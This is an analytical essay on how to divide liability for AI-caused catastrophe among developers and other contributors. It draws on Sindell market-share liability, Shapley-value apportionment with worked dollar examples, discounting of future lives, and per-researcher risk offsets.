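Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that drug companies sold between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Daughters exposed to it in the womb could develop cancer ten or more years later. Sindell couldn't find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), four of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California let her sue anyway, provided that she sued the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already been dismissed from the case because it showed that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

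The three dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay when it very probably did not cause the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that the errors roughly cancel out over many cases. A company that made 20% of the pills caused about 20% of the injuries, so paying 20% of every claim costs it about as much as paying its own victims in full.

If A has 50% of the AI market, B 30% and C 20%, they would owe $45 million, $27 million and $18 million respectively. These amounts are easy to calculate, but they would be the same whether or not A's method was essential. DES makers all used the same formula, so a pill was equally dangerous whoever made it. AI developers use different methods, and sales don't measure how dangerous each method is. Friedman's risk weights for pooled liability have a similar weakness.

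Each harmful pill came from one manufacturer, though nobody knew which, whereas several AI developers' work may combine to cause a single disaster. This difference affects incentives, as van Velthoven and van Wijck explain in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*. Earlier research found that proportional shares can make companies suitably careful when the cause is uncertain, but tend not to when several causes act jointly.

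Sindell had also argued that the manufacturers acted together, because they relied on each other's tests and marketing methods. The Supreme Court of California rejected this because companies commonly use each other's methods, and treating that as joint action would make almost any manufacturer liable for the defective products of its whole industry. So although *Sindell* loosened the rules on causation, it offers little support for holding a developer liable because a rival copied its work.

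### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Under this rule, a developer's share, called its Shapley value, is the expected harm it adds by publishing, averaged over every order in which the developers could publish one at a time. Three developers can publish in six orders, and in each order one of them completes the dangerous combination and adds the whole $90 million.

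| Order | Who adds $90 million if any two suffice | Who adds $90 million if A is essential |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |

If any two of the three methods are enough to cause the harm, the developer who publishes second adds the harm. Each developer is second in two of the six possible orders, so each owes two-sixths of the $90 million, or $30 million. If the harm requires A's method and either of the other two, A adds the harm in four orders and owes $60 million. B and C each add it in one order and owe $15 million each.

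The same shares come from a formula that uses groups instead of orders:

A's share = sum, over every group that includes A, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × (harm with A − harm without A)

Here n is the number of developers, s is the size of the group, and n! means n multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1, with 0! equal to 1. If A is essential, it makes a difference of $90 million to the group of A and B, to the group of A and C, and to all three together. The weights of these groups are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3, and two thirds of $90 million is again $60 million.

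Ferey and Dehez defend the rule by its properties:

- The shares add up to the whole harm.
- A party that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Parties in the same position pay the same.
- If there are two separate harms, each party owes the same total whether a court settles them together or one at a time.

Only the Shapley value has all four properties. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use a slightly different list of properties to derive the same rule for dividing a group's blame.

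The rule needs far more information than a court is likely to have. Ten developers can form 1,023 groups, and someone would have to estimate the harm each group would have caused without the others.

A developer's share also depends on what other developers do. Suppose a fourth developer, D, publishes a method that can replace B's or C's. A is still essential, and its share rises from $60 million to $67.5 million, even though it did nothing to deserve the increase. B and C now owe $7.5 million each instead of $15 million.

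Shapley values don't account for fault either. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that whoever contributes more to a shared task may get more of the blame, which can seem wrong if that person was the most careful. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version can match the two steps that American legal guidance recommends, dividing first by causation and then by responsibility. This version gives more weight to orders in which the parties most at fault come late. If A is essential but B and C are each twice as much at fault as A, A's share falls from $60 million to $42 million, and B and C owe $24 million each.

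Dividing the cost fairly can still create the wrong incentives. Suppose A is essential, B and C are going ahead regardless, and A expects to earn $70 million by publishing its method. Publishing would add $90 million of expected harm, so A should not publish. But A's Shapley share is only $60 million, so it publishes and makes $10 million after paying its share. A would not publish if it faced the but-for charge of $90 million.

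The but-for test does worse when any two of the three methods are enough to cause the harm. If all three developers publish and each earns $10 million, together they gain $30 million and cause $90 million of harm. Each one's but-for charge is zero because the other two methods would cause the harm anyway, so none has a reason to withdraw. A Shapley charge of $30 million each would make publishing unprofitable for all of them. A government that mainly wants to change one developer's decision should charge for the harm that decision adds, but it needs something like the Shapley value to divide a fixed bill.

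Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, averages in a similar way over two causes of racing rather than over companies. In Gan's model, three racing developers have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 6% if a common rule sets their pace. They race partly to win commercial leadership, and partly because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the three of them. Removing the contest for leadership first lowers the chance to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. Removing it second, after making each developer count the whole danger, lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, so the contest seems to explain 39%. The contest's share is more than twice as large when it is removed first, and the average of the two shares is 65%. Gan took the 75% from a hypothetical scenario, so these numbers aren't forecasts.

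Some contributors may be unable to pay their shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a legal rule under which a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to cover the share of another defendant who has no money. If courts treated Shapley shares as fault and B and C were bankrupt, A would owe all $90 million in the case where it was essential. In the case where any two methods sufficed, A would pay only its own $30 million and the victims would lose the rest.

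### From a share to a charge

Charging a developer before any harm occurs requires several more estimates:

charge = rise in probability × size of harm × share ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The rise in probability is the combined effect of all the contributors. If an expert has already estimated the rise due to one developer, that estimate includes the developer's share, so multiplying it by the share would make the charge too small.

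In the earlier example, A owed $10 million, a tenth of the expected cost of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the disaster is ten years away, discounting at 3% a year (dividing by 1.03 ten times) reduces this to $7.4 million. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Term | Starting value | Lower charge | Higher charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000: $74,000 | 1 in 100: $74 million |
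| Size of harm | $100 billion | $10 billion: $740,000 | $16 trillion: $1.2 billion |
| A's share | 10% | 1%: $740,000 | Two-thirds: $50 million |
| Discount rate | 3% | 5%: $6.1 million | 0%: $10 million |
| Years until the harm | 10 | 50: $2.3 million | 3: $9.2 million |

Choosing the lower charge in every row gives a total of $87. Choosing the higher one every time gives $107 billion.

For a disaster within ten years, the discount rate matters much less than the probability or the size of the harm. Even the wording of a survey question can matter more than the discount rate. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh that the Australian Treasury published, describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was phrased. A charge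 based on the 10% estimate would be twice as large.

### Harm to people in the future

Discounting matters much more when the victims would live centuries from now. According to Leigh, economists commonly discount the future at 3% to 5% a year. This makes sense for money, because a fund that earns 3% a year needs only about $74 today to pay a $100 hospital bill in ten years. Future people may also be richer, so losing $100 would hurt them less.

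Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. At that rate, one life now would be worth about 39 billion lives in 500 years. At 3%, the figure is about 2.6 million, which is almost as hard to accept.

Supporters of discounting can reply that people care more about those close to them in time, and that future people may never exist. The second point is a good reason to weight future lives by the chance that they will exist, but that chance needn't shrink by 3% every year. A regulator can discount money without discounting lives, but if it values each life at $10 million, it has to raise that value at the same rate as it discounts money.

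If future lives aren't discounted, developers can be liable for large sums over tiny risks. Suppose extinction would prevent ten trillion people from ever living, and a regulator values each life at $10 million. A developer that added a one in a trillion chance of extinction would then owe $100 million, and almost any research might carry a risk that small. Many people would also deny that someone who never exists has lost anything. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people who die, but the harm doesn't include the lives that would have followed.

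The case for large charges doesn't depend on settling this. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculates that it is worth spending 1% of national income a year on reducing AI's existential risk, even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main selfish scenario, the figure is over 8%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even with a discount rate of 3% and the assumption that the technology would raise economic growth to 30% a year. These results concern what society should do about the total risk, so one developer's charge would still depend on its share.

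### An offset for every researcher

An early forum estimate used the cost of canceling the risk instead of the size of the harm. By this estimate, whoever hires an AI researcher should pay an offset of about $45,000 a year.

The calculation started from a profile of AI risk for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which Wiblin put funding for work on the problem at $10 million a year and estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. If another $10 million removes 1% of the risk, $1 billion removes all of it. Dividing $1 billion among the world's roughly 20,000 AI researchers gives $50,000 each, close to the figure in the post. A safety researcher cost about $100,000 a year, so an employer could instead hire one for every two capabilities researchers.

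The weakest assumption is that each additional $10 million buys as much safety as the last. Wiblin's estimate was for a doubling. If every doubling removes another 1% of the risk, the next one costs $20 million and the one after that $40 million. Adding $1 billion to the original $10 million is fewer than seven doublings, so it would remove about 7% of the risk rather than all of it.

The post also assigns all the responsibility to researchers. If investors, managers and chip makers bear four-fifths of it, the offset falls to $9,000 per researcher. If researchers bear all of it but only 2,000 of the 20,000 do work that adds to the risk, the offset is $450,000 for each of those 2,000 and zero for the rest. A flat charge would be the same for someone who trains a model to sort apples as for someone who trains frontier models.

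Calculating the charge from the expected harm gives a much larger figure. At $10 million a life, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 trillion, or $4 billion per researcher. If $1 billion a year could remove that risk, the smaller charge would be the sensible one, and governments should spend the money. The case for the offset therefore depends on whether money can buy enough safety.

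### Who else belongs on the list

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that everyone who shapes an AI system has a duty of care. Investors and developers choose what the system is for, the companies that deploy it choose its audience and safeguards, and users choose their instructions. Hilbert would divide liability according to how specific each party's intentions were and what it could foresee, but considers how to set each share an unsolved problem. In one lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Google remained a defendant even though it had not deployed the chatbot, because it had allegedly supplied the chatbot company with basic technology while knowing the risks.

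There is a strong case for including chip makers among the contributors. According to Gan, Nvidia signed a White House agreement on AI safety in September 2026 alongside five developers, so it can hardly claim to be unaware of the dangers. Including Nvidia would change every contributor's share. If the disaster needs A's method, Nvidia's chips, and either B's method or C's, then under the Shapley value A and Nvidia would each pay $37.5 million, and B and C would each pay $7.5 million. A's share would fall by more than a third even though its conduct had not changed.

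Investors profit from A's work and often influence it, but charging A already lowers the value of their shares. Billing them separately would charge them twice for the same harm, unless they had contributed to the harm themselves, for example by pressing A to skip tests.

Counting governments as contributors would reduce what the companies owe and make the public pay for part of its own compensation, because government money comes from taxpayers, who include many of the victims. Governments do pay for research, approve data centers and decide whether to regulate, and many of them could have prevented the harm more easily than any one company. But a better response to a negligent government is to make it regulate.

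Users' payments help fund the next model. According to another forum estimate, offsetting a dollar spent on a chatbot subscription would take a donation of 87 cents on average. The median was only 6 cents; a small chance of very great harm raised the average. It would be absurd to bill millions of people a few cents each, and developers who were charged would pass the charge on to users through higher prices. But someone who deliberately uses a model to attack others should be billed as a later actor.

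### Whether a rough share is better than none

Any of these shares would be rough. The Supreme Court of California accepted that it could not calculate market shares exactly, and said that a jury deciding on a division "may make it the best it can". Hilbert reports that about 60% of the American vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't even find that the vaccine caused the injury.

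Charging A nothing treats its share as zero, which is often a bad estimate. If A's correct share is $30 million, any charge between zero and $60 million is closer to it than no charge. So when A has clearly added to the risk and only the amount is uncertain, a rough charge is fairer to the victims than none, and not obviously unfair to A.

That argument fails if A may have reduced the risk, because even a small charge would then move A further from the right amount. Until someone can measure developers' net effects, a large charge based on a guess would be hard to defend, though a modest one could still pay for inspections. A government that wants to charge more could start with a presumed share and let each developer try to prove that it should pay less. *Sindell* similarly let drug companies prove that they hadn't made the pills.
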